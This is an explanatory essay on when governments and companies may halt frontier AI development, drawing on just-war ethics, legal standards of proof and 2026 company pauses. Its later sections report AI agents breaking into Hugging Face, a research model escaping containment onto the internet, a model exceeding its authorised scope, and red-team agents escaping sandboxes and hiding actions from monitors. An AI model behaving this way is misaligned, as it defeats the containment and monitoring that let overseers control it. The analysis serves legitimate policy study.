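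The threshold formula leads to much the same conclusion. A process rule has a small F, so weak evidence is enough to justify it, whereas a ban on a type of research has a large F and needs much stronger evidence. In their essay, Bommasani and his co-authors reserved their high standard for highly committal policies. They also called for a registry, testing and incident reporting, but did not give regulators a definite role in any of them. The two sides were closer on such rules than the argument about motives suggests.

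They remain further apart on bans and compulsory halts, where a process rule can only help supply the evidence. Critics of process rules add that the reports could lead to lawsuits and stricter laws. Casper and colleagues answer that if this happens, it will be because the information persuaded people, and that a democracy should not need protection from information. This is a good answer to companies that fear scrutiny, but a weaker one to a small developer that can't afford lawyers.

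Process rules have made more progress than bans. California has since passed SB 53, which requires transparency about safety frameworks and incidents, though Bengio and colleagues consider it too early to judge the effects of such laws. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which summarises where an international group of AI researchers agree, calls on policymakers to set up "evidence-generating reporting infrastructure" for frontier developers. The designers of that infrastructure could start from the decisions regulators will have to make. For example, a regulator inspecting a developer could use a record of which team used which chips, and for what, to decide whether to order a halt or drop the case.

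## Whether acting on uncertain evidence is justified

If the regulator in the earlier example halted every developer its monitor flagged, the benefits would exceed the costs by 4,600 units. But 490 of the 670 halted developers would be innocent, and each would lose 90 days of work to make other people safer. Someone who cares only about totals would accept that, but most people want a further reason before a government coerces a company that has probably done nothing wrong.

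People disagree about what could justify halting frontier AI development when a developer's intentions are uncertain. Supporters of precaution think a grave enough danger is sufficient. Others hold that imposing grave risks on people without their consent is wrong, whatever the developer intends, so a government may stop anyone who does it. A stricter view requires proof of wrongdoing before any coercion. A fourth view allows early action on weaker evidence, as long as independent institutions control that action.

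Much of the argument comes from the ethics of war, because governments have often had to decide whether to strike on suspicion. An attack is pre-emptive if it responds to a threat the enemy is about to carry out, and preventive if the threat may only arise later. Most action against an AI developer would be preventive, since a training run can finish months before anyone uses the model to do harm.

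### Precaution as a rule for everyone

The US government relied on precaution in its National Security Strategy of September 2002. It argued that "the greater the threat, the greater is the risk of inaction" and claimed a right to act even if the time and place of an attack remained uncertain. Shue (2005), in *Preemption, Prevention and Predation*, points out that the government called this pre-emption although it was defending preventive war.

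Luban (2004), in *Preventive War*, tests a general permission for preventive war by asking what would happen if most states followed it most of the time. He concludes that it would fail even if every leader were honest. It would allow many more wars, based on judgements that reasonable people dispute and frightened people make badly. It would also make rivals legitimate targets for each other. He cites Henry Kissinger, who supported action against Iraq but warned that a universal right of prevention would let India and Pakistan attack each other.

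Shue uses an argument by the economist Thomas Schelling to explain how a rule allowing first strikes turns rivals into threats. If two rivals both accept that nobody may strike first, each can safely wait, and each knows that the other can too. Once striking first becomes acceptable, each has to fear an attack, partly because the other now fears one too, and either could attack and truthfully call it self-defence.

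A similar cycle could develop with AI. If a government announces it will sabotage any foreign project it finds suspicious, careful projects have a reason to hide their chips and finish quickly. Secrecy then becomes even weaker evidence of guilt.

Shue allows one exception, for enemies whose plans do not depend on what anyone else does, because striking first cannot make them more hostile. But the attacker has to identify them correctly, since hitting anyone else gives that party a reason to fight. A developer determined to seize power might be such an enemy, but a government that is 27% sure that a project exists is far from knowing whether its owners are determined to seize power.

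Precaution works much better in domestic regulation than between states, because a company cannot respond to an inspection with military force or apply the same rule to its regulator. Aviation regulators already act on uncertain evidence. After two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people, China's regulator grounded the model on 11 March 2019. The US Federal Aviation Administration said the next day that it had no basis to ground it, then did so on 13 March after new satellite data showed similarities between the crashes. Neither regulator had proved that Boeing had done anything wrong. Investigators later found that flight-control software had contributed to both crashes.

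China's regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on weaker evidence than the American regulator required. It was right about the danger, but a single case cannot show how often such caution would be mistaken. The American grounding lasted 20 months, so a developer facing a "temporary" halt can fairly ask who decides when it ends.

### Imposing risk without consent

A man who points a revolver with one loaded chamber at a sleeping stranger and pulls the trigger has wronged her, even if he bore her no ill will and she wakes up unharmed. By the same reasoning, a developer that secretly trains a prohibited model wrongs everyone the model might harm, even if the run ends without an accident. A regulator that accepts this reasoning does not have to prove hostile intent to justify acting.

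The principle needs a limit, because every driver exposes pedestrians to some risk of death. In 2003 the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Driving might pass this test, since pedestrians also use ambulances and the same traffic laws apply to everyone. A frontier training run might pass it too, if a legislature has set the conditions and the public shares the benefits. A concealed run fails the test because nobody outside the project has had a chance to object.

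People in other countries have no vote on those conditions, even when the developer obeys them. The objection that people did not consent is therefore stronger across borders, where enforcement is hardest.

This reasoning explains why running a prohibited model could be wrong, but a regulator can't use it to determine whether a particular company is running one. If the probability is 27%, the company has probably imposed no such risk, and a regulator that acted against it would be imposing a burden without consent. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick thought that society may forbid a person with epilepsy to drive, even though they might never hurt anyone, but must compensate them for the disadvantage.

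A regulator could compensate any developer it halts by mistake. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a halt costs an innocent developer $20 million and the regulator halts 100 developers. If each has a 27% chance of having crossed the line, the regulator should expect to owe 73 of them a total of $1.46 billion, or about $54 million for each real crossing it stops. If the chance is 72%, the total falls to $560 million, or about $8 million per crossing. Having to pay would discourage careless halts and make it fairer to act early.

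Compensation cannot make up for killing people in an attack on a data centre. Such an attack would also expose millions of others to a risk of war without their consent. A government that objects to risk imposed without consent has to count the risks it creates itself. This principle supports licences, inspections and compulsory insurance at home, and demands for information and safeguards from foreign projects. It could justify force only if the force removed much more risk than it created and nothing milder would work.

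### Proof before coercion

Courts generally do not punish people for something they might have done. Someone who applies this principle to AI would let a regulator investigate a company at 27% but not take away its computers. The principle is somewhat flexible, because the law requires different amounts of proof for different measures. The table simplifies the usual American standards.

| Measure | What the authorities or the applicant must show |
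|---|---|
| Routine inspection of a business | A neutral plan for choosing whom to inspect, with no evidence needed against the particular business |
| Search warrant | Probable cause to expect evidence of a violation |
| Emergency court order of up to 14 days, made without hearing the other side | Immediate and irreparable harm before the court could hold a hearing |
| Preliminary injunction, which lasts until trial | A likely win at trial and likely irreparable harm, among other conditions |
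| Damages | That the claim is more likely true than not |
| Indefinite confinement of a mentally ill person | Clear and convincing evidence |
| Criminal conviction | Proof beyond reasonable doubt |

Legal standards of proof, like decision thresholds, rise with the harm a mistake would do. The jurist William Blackstone thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer. If a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, a conviction requires a probability of guilt of at least 10/11, or about 91%.

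Judges rarely use percentages for the lower standards. In *Maryland v. Pringle* (2003), the US Supreme Court held that police had probable cause to arrest one of three men in a car containing cocaine, although none of them had admitted owning it. The Court declined to express probable cause as a number. Still, a 27% suspicion based on a tested monitor may be nearly enough to justify a search.

#### Injunctions and emergency orders

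A judge can issue an injunction against harm that has not happened yet. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), a case about naval sonar and whales, the Supreme Court held that an applicant must show that irreparable harm is likely, not just possible. The applicant must normally also show that it is likely to win at trial. A regulator whose estimate is 27% would usually fail that test, while one whose estimate is 72% would have a good chance of passing. Some appeals courts accept a weaker case on the merits if refusing the order would hurt the applicant much more than granting it would hurt the other side, a comparison similar to the one in the threshold formula.

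Judges can also adjust the timing of an order to the strength of the evidence. In the 1970s the Reserve Mining Company was dumping waste containing asbestos-like fibres into Lake Superior, which supplied drinking water to nearby towns. A trial judge ordered it to stop immediately in April 1974. An appeals court suspended the order within days and ruled in 1975 that nobody had shown harm to be more likely than not. But it found the danger serious enough to require the company to stop within a reasonable time, and the company switched to disposal on land in 1980. Allowing this delay was a sensible compromise for a hazard that builds up over decades, but it would suit a training run badly, since the run could finish long before the deadline.

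The US Food and Drug Administration can suspend a food factory's registration if the factory's food has a reasonable probability of causing serious illness or death. The suspension stops the factory from selling food in the country. The agency must offer the owner a hearing within two business days, so the owner can contest the evidence quickly, but the food stays off the market in the meantime.

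American law has even allowed officials to destroy property before a hearing. In *North American Cold Storage v. Chicago* (1908), city officials tried to seize and destroy 47 barrels of poultry that they considered rotten. The Supreme Court held that they could do so first and defend the decision later, if the owner sued for damages. The case gives supporters of early action only a weak precedent for AI, because an inspector can smell rotten poultry, and a court can order the city to pay for it if he is mistaken. Officials also seldom need to destroy computers, since they can lock the building instead.

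#### What counts as proof

Quarantine is hard to justify if restrictions require proof of wrongdoing, because a person with an infectious disease may have done nothing wrong. The best reply is that officials should have to prove danger instead of fault. For AI, they would have to prove that a prohibited training run exists. Whether the company started it on purpose would affect the penalty.

A probability above 50% may not count as proof. In an example from L. Jonathan Cohen's *The Probable and the Provable* (1977), 1,000 people attend a rodeo and only 499 have paid. Anyone picked at random probably didn't pay, yet it seems wrong for a court to make him pay on that basis. The 72% suspicion of the developer has some of the same weakness. In the earlier example, 175 developers show both warning signs and 49 of them are innocent. A regulator that seized the computers of all 175 would have no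 evidence distinguishing those 49 from the rest.

An inspection can provide evidence about the particular company. If the company refuses one, a rule like the rewritten red line lets the regulator impose a halt for the refusal. The regulator can prove the refusal even if it is still only 27% sure about the run.

Between states, the demand for proof is mainly a restraint that a government places on itself. It almost rules out using force on suspicion alone, since evidence from spies and satellites would seldom meet the standard of a criminal court.

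### Force against a threat that has not yet arrived

The best-known legal test for anticipatory force comes from an 1837 incident. British forces from Canada crossed the border to attack the *Caroline*, an American steamer that had been supplying Canadian rebels. They killed an American citizen, set the ship on fire and sent it over Niagara Falls, according to the Historical Society of the New York Courts' *People v. Alexander McLeod, 1841*. New York later arrested Alexander McLeod, a Canadian who had boasted of taking part, and charged him with murder and arson.

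US Secretary of State Daniel Webster took up the dispute with Britain. In a letter of 24 April 1841, quoted in Forcese's *Debate*, he wrote that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". It also had to show that its forces had done "nothing unreasonable or excessive". Lawyers have drawn requirements of necessity, proportionality and imminence from the letter. Forcese's *The Merits of the Case* reports that scholars still disagree about whether the raid met them.

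Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves a state's right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Read literally, this would require a state to wait until it is attacked. Many lawyers interpret it more broadly, and the Lieber Institute's *When the Defender Is the Attacker and Does It Matter?* describes a right to respond to an actual or imminent attack. Hardly anyone thinks it permits preventive war. Article 51 also requires states to report any use of force in self-defence to the Security Council immediately.

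Almost any reading of the *Caroline* test would rule out using force to stop a suspicious training run. The run lasts weeks or months, which leaves time for deliberation, and a government has other means, such as protest, negotiation and sanctions. The result might differ if a government learned that its rival was about to use a finished model in an attack.

A test that allows action only when an attack is imminent may allow it too late. If a model can copy itself or its owner can distribute it, the last chance to stop it may come months before any attack.

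#### Walzer on sufficient threat

Walzer's test in *Just and Unjust Wars* partly answers the complaint. He rejects preventive war because it means killing soldiers who may never have become a danger. But he thinks a state may strike before an attack is imminent if it faces a sufficient threat, meaning that the enemy clearly intends to injure it and is actively preparing to do so, and that waiting would greatly increase the risk.

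Walzer's example is Israel's attack on Egypt on 5 June 1967. In the preceding weeks Egypt had massed troops in Sinai, expelled UN peacekeepers and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships. Israel had said for years that it would treat a closure as a cause for war, so Egypt had crossed a declared red line. President Nasser then announced that if war came, Egypt's goal would be to destroy Israel. Israel could not wait indefinitely because its army depended on reservists, who could stay mobilized for only a short time. Walzer thinks Egypt probably did not intend to start the war, but he still judges the Israeli strike legitimate.

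He argues that Egypt's conduct and aims as a whole justified starting the violence, and that crossing the declared line would not have been enough by itself. Under his test, crossing a red line on AI would be part of the case for force, but the state would still have to show intent and the danger of waiting.

A concealed training run might meet the condition about waiting, but it would usually fail the one about intent, because governments train frontier models for commerce and prestige as well as for war. It is hard to say whether the run counts as preparation. Walzer says the ordinary military build-up of an arms race is not a threat unless it breaks a limit the parties have formally or tacitly agreed on. A secret run that breached a treaty would therefore look much worse than the same run without a treaty. The United States and China have no binding limit on frontier training, so neither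 could now use this argument against the other.

Walzer also thinks that states are justified in acting sooner than individuals in a settled society are, because states have no police to call. This seems right about violence. But milder measures can be justified sooner within a settled society than between states, because a regulator can send inspectors on a suspicion far too weak to justify force against another state.

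#### Luban's narrow exception

Luban rejects a general doctrine of preventive war but accepts a narrow one. He thinks Britain and France would have had good grounds to attack Nazi Germany in the mid-1930s, when its ideology and rearmament already showed what it planned. His exception covers only "rogue states", which combine militarism, an ideology that favours violence, a record of using it and a growing ability to threaten others. Only the threatened state may act, so Iran or Israel might have had a case for attacking an Iraq with a real nuclear programme, but the United States would not.

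For such states, Luban measures imminence by probability instead of time. An attack counts as imminent if its probability is above a high threshold (he uses 80% as an illustration). *Rethinking Preemption and Prevention* also replaces the distinction based on time with the question of how certain it is that unjustified violations of rights will follow. In *Optimal War and Jus Ad Bellum*, Posner and Sykes (2005) use a formal model of decisions about rogue states to reach a related result, that extending self-defence can be proper under certain conditions.

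Measuring imminence by probability has an obvious loophole. If an enemy has a 10% chance of attacking each year, the chance of at least one attack passes 80% after a little more than 15 years:

1 − 0.9^N = 0.8, so N = log 0.2 / log 0.9 ≈ 15.3 years

Luban does not consider an attack imminent just because a yearly risk of 10% adds up to a high probability over many years. A yearly risk of 10% suggests that the enemy has no present plan to attack, and the total reflects the chance that something will change. He wants evidence of what the enemy is doing and intends to do. The same objection applies to anyone who adds up small annual risks from an AI project over several decades and treats the total as grounds for attacking it today.

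His 80% also refers to an attack, whereas the 72% in the example refers only to the existence of a training run. Suppose, for illustration, that if the run exists, there is a 20% chance that the government behind it plans to attack with the resulting model. The probability of a planned attack is then 0.72 × 0.20, or about 14%, and it would be only 20% even if the run were certain to exist.

Luban also excludes threats whose seriousness does not depend on deliberate acts by the target, a limit that matters more for AI than the percentage. Otherwise, he argues, a state that released large amounts of greenhouse gas would become a legitimate military target. The same limit would rule out attacking a foreign laboratory that might lose control of its model through carelessness, however great the danger.

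People who object to imposing risk without consent will find this hard to accept, since accidents can kill people just as attacks can. *Risking aggression*, a paper on preventive war, describes the same burden on potential victims, who must tolerate a threat out of respect for the rights of a state that has not yet attacked. Luban's reason for the limit is still a good one. Many states run dangerous laboratories, factories and reactors, and allowing their neighbours to bomb them for carelessness would start many wars. A careless foreign government is also more likely than a hostile one to accept help or a warning.

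### Answering for the decision before and after

In *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004), Buchanan and Keohane argue that preventive war can be justified only within institutions that hold both its supporters and its opponents accountable. Under their proposal, a state that wants to act must first enter into a contract with a diverse group of other states. It must also present its evidence to the UN Security Council and agree to have an impartial body review the operation afterwards. If the review finds that the state misrepresented the threat or used disproportionate force, it faces sanctions. States that blocked a justified action can also face sanctions. If the Council refuses, the state may take its case to a coalition of democracies with its own procedures for holding states to account.

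The idea of penalising opponents is unusual, and a calculation shows what it could achieve. Let W be the penalty for supporting an action that turns out to be mistaken, and K the penalty for opposing one that turns out to have been necessary. A state that puts the probability of a crossing at p expects to lose (1 − p) × W if it votes in favour and p × K if it votes against. It does better to vote in favour when

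p > W / (W + K)

This has the same form as the decision threshold. If the penalties are in the same ratio as the harms, self-interested states will vote as if they cared about both kinds of error. The earlier example had a threshold of 80% for destroying equipment, so W would have to be four times K in that case. If there is no penalty for opposition, K is zero and the safest vote is always no.

The calculation assumes that the facts become known afterwards. Luban doubts that they can in a preventive war, because nobody learns what the enemy would have done. A red line defined by conduct is easier to review, since a training run either took place or did not. But an attack that destroys the computers may also destroy evidence of the run, so an attacker that expects a review has a reason to preserve evidence and use less violent means.

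Without such a system, the wrong people can suffer for an error. After the failure to find the weapons in Iraq, The American Interest's *The Future of Preemption* (2005) predicted that another American preventive war would find almost no support, even at home. That would hurt whoever needed support against a later, real threat. Steinberg (2005), in *Preventive War a Useful Tool*, wanted to avoid this outcome. He opposed unilateral wars of regime change but wanted to keep a more limited and legitimate form of preventive force available for purposes such as stopping the spread of weapons or deadly disease.

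Within one country, most of the institutions already exist. A judge can examine the evidence before a search, the company can contest a halt within days, and a court can award damages if the regulator acted unlawfully. Penalties for inaction are much rarer. An official who ignores a sound warning may face a legislative inquiry, but only if a disaster follows. A regulator could improve on this by recording its reasons for each decision not to act and letting an independent reviewer examine a sample.

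The scheme has a serious weakness in disputes between states. The United States and China have the leading AI projects, and each can veto any Security Council resolution. A coalition of democracies could get around a Chinese veto, but China would have little reason to accept its findings. Presenting evidence to a large group also reveals how a spy or satellite obtained it and warns the suspected project. A government can still adopt parts of the scheme by itself, such as publishing the standard of evidence it will use, showing its intelligence to a small neutral panel and promising compensation if it is wrong. These steps would make the government more credible but would not give it the authority of a court.

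### A concealed training run at 27% and at 72%

A regulator suspects that a company in its own country is hiding a prohibited training run. The probability is 27% after the monitor's flag and rises to 72% after the unexplained chip purchase. For each view and measure, the table shows the lower of these two probabilities at which the view would allow the measure. "Neither" means that even 72% is too low. The entries are judgements, since people who share a view can apply it differently.

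| Measure | Precaution | No grave risk without consent | Proof of wrongdoing | Institutional checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | 27% | 27% | 27%, as an investigation | 27%, with a warrant if the law requires one |
| 14-day halt | 27% | 27%, with compensation for the innocent | 27%, if a court finds that waiting would cause irreparable harm | 27%, with a prompt hearing |
| 90-day halt | 27% | 72% | 72%, as an injunction | 72%, after a hearing |
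| Permanent seizure of the chips and model | 27% in its strong form | 72%, if nothing milder would stop the risk | Neither, until an inspection confirms the run | Neither without a full hearing |
| Destruction of the equipment | 27% in its strong form | Neither, since the regulator can lock the building | Neither | Neither |

At 27%, all four views allow an inspection and, under the stated conditions, a short halt during it. The halt keeps the company from finishing or deleting the run before the inspectors have examined it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the halt does 3 units of harm to an innocent company and raises the benefit of inspecting a guilty one from 50 units to 65. The inspection and halt together are worth about 14.5 units, compared with 12.7 for the inspection alone and 6.9 for a 90-day halt.

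If the regulator can keep renewing the two-week halt, the company could lose a year of work on evidence that justified stopping for only two weeks. A workable rule would end the halt automatically unless the inspectors find something that strengthens the case for it, and would require a judge to approve any extension.

At a 72% probability of guilt, most people on all sides would accept a 90-day halt, but they disagree about seizing the company's chips. A supporter of strong precaution would seize them at once, because a guilty company could use them again. Someone who requires proof would object that 49 of the 175 companies with the same evidence against them are innocent. The objection is persuasive here because the regulator loses little by waiting, since it can freeze the chips during the halt and seize them later if inspectors confirm the run. Most of the disagreement disappears if the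 company refuses to let the inspectors in.

If the same evidence points to a project in another country, all four views allow the suspecting government to request an inspection at 27% and offer a short pause in its own comparable work in exchange. The other government can refuse both. The case for non-violent pressure is stronger at 72%, but a government can't impose a reversible halt on a foreign project by court order, so it may have to choose between measures the project can ignore and ones that damage it.

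The views divide more sharply over sabotage. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) defends the proposal that MIRI criticised, under which a state would sabotage projects it sees as an imminent threat to its survival. A supporter of strong precaution could approve of such sabotage at 27%. Webster's test would forbid it at 72%, and so would Luban's unless the project belonged to a rogue state with a plan to attack. Walzer's test would require evidence of hostile intent, which neither the flag nor the chip purchase provides. Buchanan and Keohane would have the government take the matter to the Security Council.

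Some also support the most destructive option, an airstrike. MIRI recalls an earlier proposal that countries in an AI agreement should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" if a country outside it broke the agreement's limits. If the probability that a run was taking place were 72%, a strike would have a 28% chance of killing people over a run that never took place. Better intelligence might raise the probability to 99%, but the attacking state would still have to show that the run was likely to lead to an attack or an uncontrollable accident, and that no milder measure could have stopped it in time.

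## Choosing, carrying out and ending a halt

A regulator with good reason to act against a developer in its own country still has to choose what to stop. It can order a halt to a model's release, its use inside the company or the training of its successor. The developer can continue much of its other work under any one of these orders.

### Six responses

The table lists responses roughly from mildest to harshest. The notice periods are rough judgements, and the second column is written for a country with suitable laws, which few countries have.

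| Response | Who could order it | Notice | Reversibility | What the developer can do in the meantime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand for records | The regulator | Days or weeks | Full, unless officials leak secrets | Continue all its work and, if it is dishonest, alter the records |
| Inspection | The regulator, with a warrant if the law requires one | None to 48 hours | Full, unless inspectors leak secrets | Continue all its work, perhaps at a site the inspectors don't know about |
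| Restriction of internal use | The developer or the regulator | Hours | Full, apart from lost working time | Train models, sell existing ones and use older ones for research |
| Deployment ban | The regulator | Weeks before a release, hours after one | Nearly full before a release; afterwards customers may have left | Train the next model and use the banned one internally |
| Halt of a training run | The developer, the regulator or a court | Minutes to days | Nearly full, since the run can resume from a saved copy | Run smaller experiments and sell existing models |
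| Withdrawal of computing power | A court, or the regulator in an emergency | Hours | Partial, since the cloud provider may rent the chips to someone else | Use its own chips or rent from another provider |

The right choice depends on the danger. A deployment ban protects the public from a model that could help amateurs make weapons, but it does not stop a model from designing its successor inside the company, so for that danger the regulator has to restrict internal use. Either measure can be partial. OpenAI gave only a few partners access to Astra's most advanced hacking features, according to Fortune's *OpenAI to limit release of its Astra model due to hacking concerns* (2026). In another case, the company cut off its own staff's access to a model, then restored limited internal use with monitoring of whole sequences of actions, according to *OpenAI pauses advanced AI model after repeated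 security evasions*.

Halting a training run destroys little work, because developers regularly save copies of the model during training. If the last copy is four hours old, the developer loses four hours of computing. The delay does more harm, but the developer can reduce that harm by using the idle chips for smaller experiments. This makes a mistaken halt less harmful, but it also makes a justified one less effective. A regulator that wants to slow a company's overall progress must halt those experiments too, or take the computing power away.

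OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face break-in in July shows one useful way to carry out a halt. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a restricted way to run code, then examined each type of work separately before letting it resume. Because the first stop was broad, nobody had to decide in the first hour which of many jobs were dangerous.

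The company prioritised safety and alignment work when it moved jobs to the more secure systems. A regulator that let a less honest developer do the same would have to watch for other projects relabelled as safety work.

Developers must also be technically able to carry out an order to stop. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that a kill switch failed in the September incident. A regulator should therefore ask developers to rehearse a halt, and should check computing logs to confirm that the chips stopped.

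### What the law allowed in December 2026

The European Union has the strongest powers over general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on them. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and ask the provider to reduce a serious risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

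These powers cover the first two rows of the table and the deployment ban. But the Act generally exempts research and development before a model reaches the market, so the Commission has no clear power to stop a training run or restrict a model that a company uses only internally. Companies that sign the Act's voluntary Code of Practice promise to continue developing a model only if its systemic risks are acceptable, but each company judges this for its own models.

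American law relies mostly on disclosure. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that also covers internal use of their models, and to report critical safety incidents to the state. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that a developer can face a fine of up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, although what legally counts as a violation remains unclear. Experts told Fortune (*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026) that OpenAI had probably spent between $4 million and $15 million on computing just to investigate the Hugging Face attack. A $1 million fine is unlikely to make such a company stop a training run.

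New York's RAISE Act also focuses on transparency and incident reports. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Neither state has given an agency a specific power to halt frontier training, nor has Congress. When OpenAI slowed its work on Astra in August, a White House official said the company had "voluntarily informed the administration", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

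On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press story *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The accord is voluntary and can't be enforced in court. It might still produce evidence, because an auditor's warning that a board ignored would help a regulator judge whether a company was reckless.

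### Amodei's five principles

Amodei's proposed federal law would fill several of these gaps. Its five principles are risk assessment requirements, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier.

UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) gives more detail on how some of them would work. Companies would have to assess risks before each new training run, before using a model internally and before selling it. They would also have to report serious incidents publicly. The mandatory tests would cover dangers involving biology, cyberattacks, loss of control and national security, and the regulator could ban the release of a model that was too dangerous.

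The speed limit is the waiting period discussed earlier. The last principle is the closest to an ordinary red line. It would mean "blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds" unless safety and security had improved to match, as quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

Amodei also wants the federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Complying with the law would not protect a company from lawsuits over harm caused by its carelessness.

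Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, objects that the plan depends entirely on the regulator. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports his complaint that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who would control a kill switch. He also expects companies with large legal teams to write the rules and keep newcomers out. The worry about officials is justified and is a reason to give developers a fast appeal. The worry about newcomers is weaker at first, because rules that apply only to frontier developers would exempt most start-ups, but a company trying to catch up would eventually have to meet them too.

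Other critics think the plan is too weak. thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports most of it but doubts that risk reports and audits would constrain companies, since a company could meet a report's formal requirements and still make it uninformative. He points out that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its main safety policy. He also says that evaluators haven't received the full "employee-like access" that Anthropic and OpenAI promised, partly because the companies have trade secrets to protect.

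Rodriguez (2026), a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, likes capability checkpoints in principle because they delay development only for as long as the safety problem lasts. But she thinks today's tests are too unreliable to show when a problem is over. Checkpoints may also come too late, because thieves could steal a dangerous model as soon as it exists.

Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His fifth principle could still lead to a long halt if models reached a threshold and nobody found the required safeguards. thezvi would like him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant country and company joined it. The answer would help legislators, who need to know whether they are voting for a short delay or a possibly endless one.

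### The halts of 2026

Companies halted work several times in 2026 without any legal order. In the table, "unclear" means that public accounts leave the point open.

| Halt | Trigger | Scope | Length | Condition for resuming | Who verified it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, after the July attack | Its agents' break-in at Hugging Face; later, signs that Astra might be Critical | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release; the largest planned run; many jobs involving Astra | Two weeks for the main pause; until 28 August for the largest run | Stronger isolation and monitoring, and more evidence of alignment | OpenAI |
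| OpenAI, September | A research model's escape onto the internet on 20 September | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | 11 days | Confidence in additional safeguards | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | The public release planned for October | Open-ended | Unclear | Unclear |
| Anthropic, summer | Came after its models broke into three organisations during tests | Outside hacking evaluations and higher-risk training environments | Several weeks for the training environments | Unclear | Unclear |
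| Anthropic, next frontier model | No incident; a decision to improve security and alignment first | Pretraining of the next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Anthropic's satisfaction with its progress | Anthropic |

Reuters relayed the Wall Street Journal's report on GPT-6.1 Astra in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*. Anthropic announced its summer suspensions in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

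A developer can act much faster than a regulator. Within a day of concluding that Astra might be Critical, OpenAI announced it in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). According to Axios, OpenAI's own framework then required it to slow development until it had the right safeguards. This is an example of a published tripwire changing what a company did.

#### Whether and why OpenAI resumed

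OpenAI resumed training after both pauses. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, it restarted its largest reinforcement learning run on 28 August, once its new safety and security requirements were in place, but kept some smaller experimental runs on hold. A research model escaped from a restricted training environment 23 days later. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reports that the upgrades made after the Hugging Face attack were insufficient.

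Before the second restart, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found unknown software flaws and configuration mistakes that let them escape their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed these weaknesses, tightened its network restrictions and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. It resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October.

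This is better evidence than a promise to be more careful, since the tests found real faults. But OpenAI said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, so a model that put in more effort might still find one. OpenAI also decided itself that the repairs were good enough. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), nobody outside OpenAI had verified the repair of the flaws found in a separate exercise by METR and Redwood Research, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors.

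#### A delay that outsiders cannot check

Nobody outside Anthropic can easily confirm its six-week delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that outsiders saw neither the original start date nor any evidence of the new one, and that Anthropic alone decides when it has done enough. The company kept selling its products and released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November.

Some evidence suggests that the delay is real. Anthropic had already told investors in its share prospectus, filed on 26 October, that it had delayed pretraining by more than a month, and it could face legal trouble if that statement were false. Constantin reports that the company has moved dozens of technical staff from its core capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and that more than 100 others are following. An inspector could settle the question by checking the computing logs, because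 a large pretraining run would be easy to see in them.

The delay probably sets progress back by less than six weeks. According to UA.News, Amodei acknowledges that smaller-scale research continues and will recover some of the lost time, though by no means all of it.

Halts can be expensive even without a fine. OpenAI says its September pause came "at a real competitive cost", and its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the work it monitors. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced its delay, but index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is poor evidence of what investors thought of the decision.

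### How companies' own lines weaken

A company that nears one of its own red lines can redefine it, move toward it in steps too small to count, or make it depend on what rivals do.

OpenAI's April 2025 framework contains examples of redefinition. It reduced the capability levels to two and stopped covering persuasion (OpenAI, *Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025). OpenAI argued that the framework should cover only dangers that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or irreversible, and said it would address persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. These reasons are defensible, but a model that became extremely persuasive would no longer trigger the framework's safeguards.

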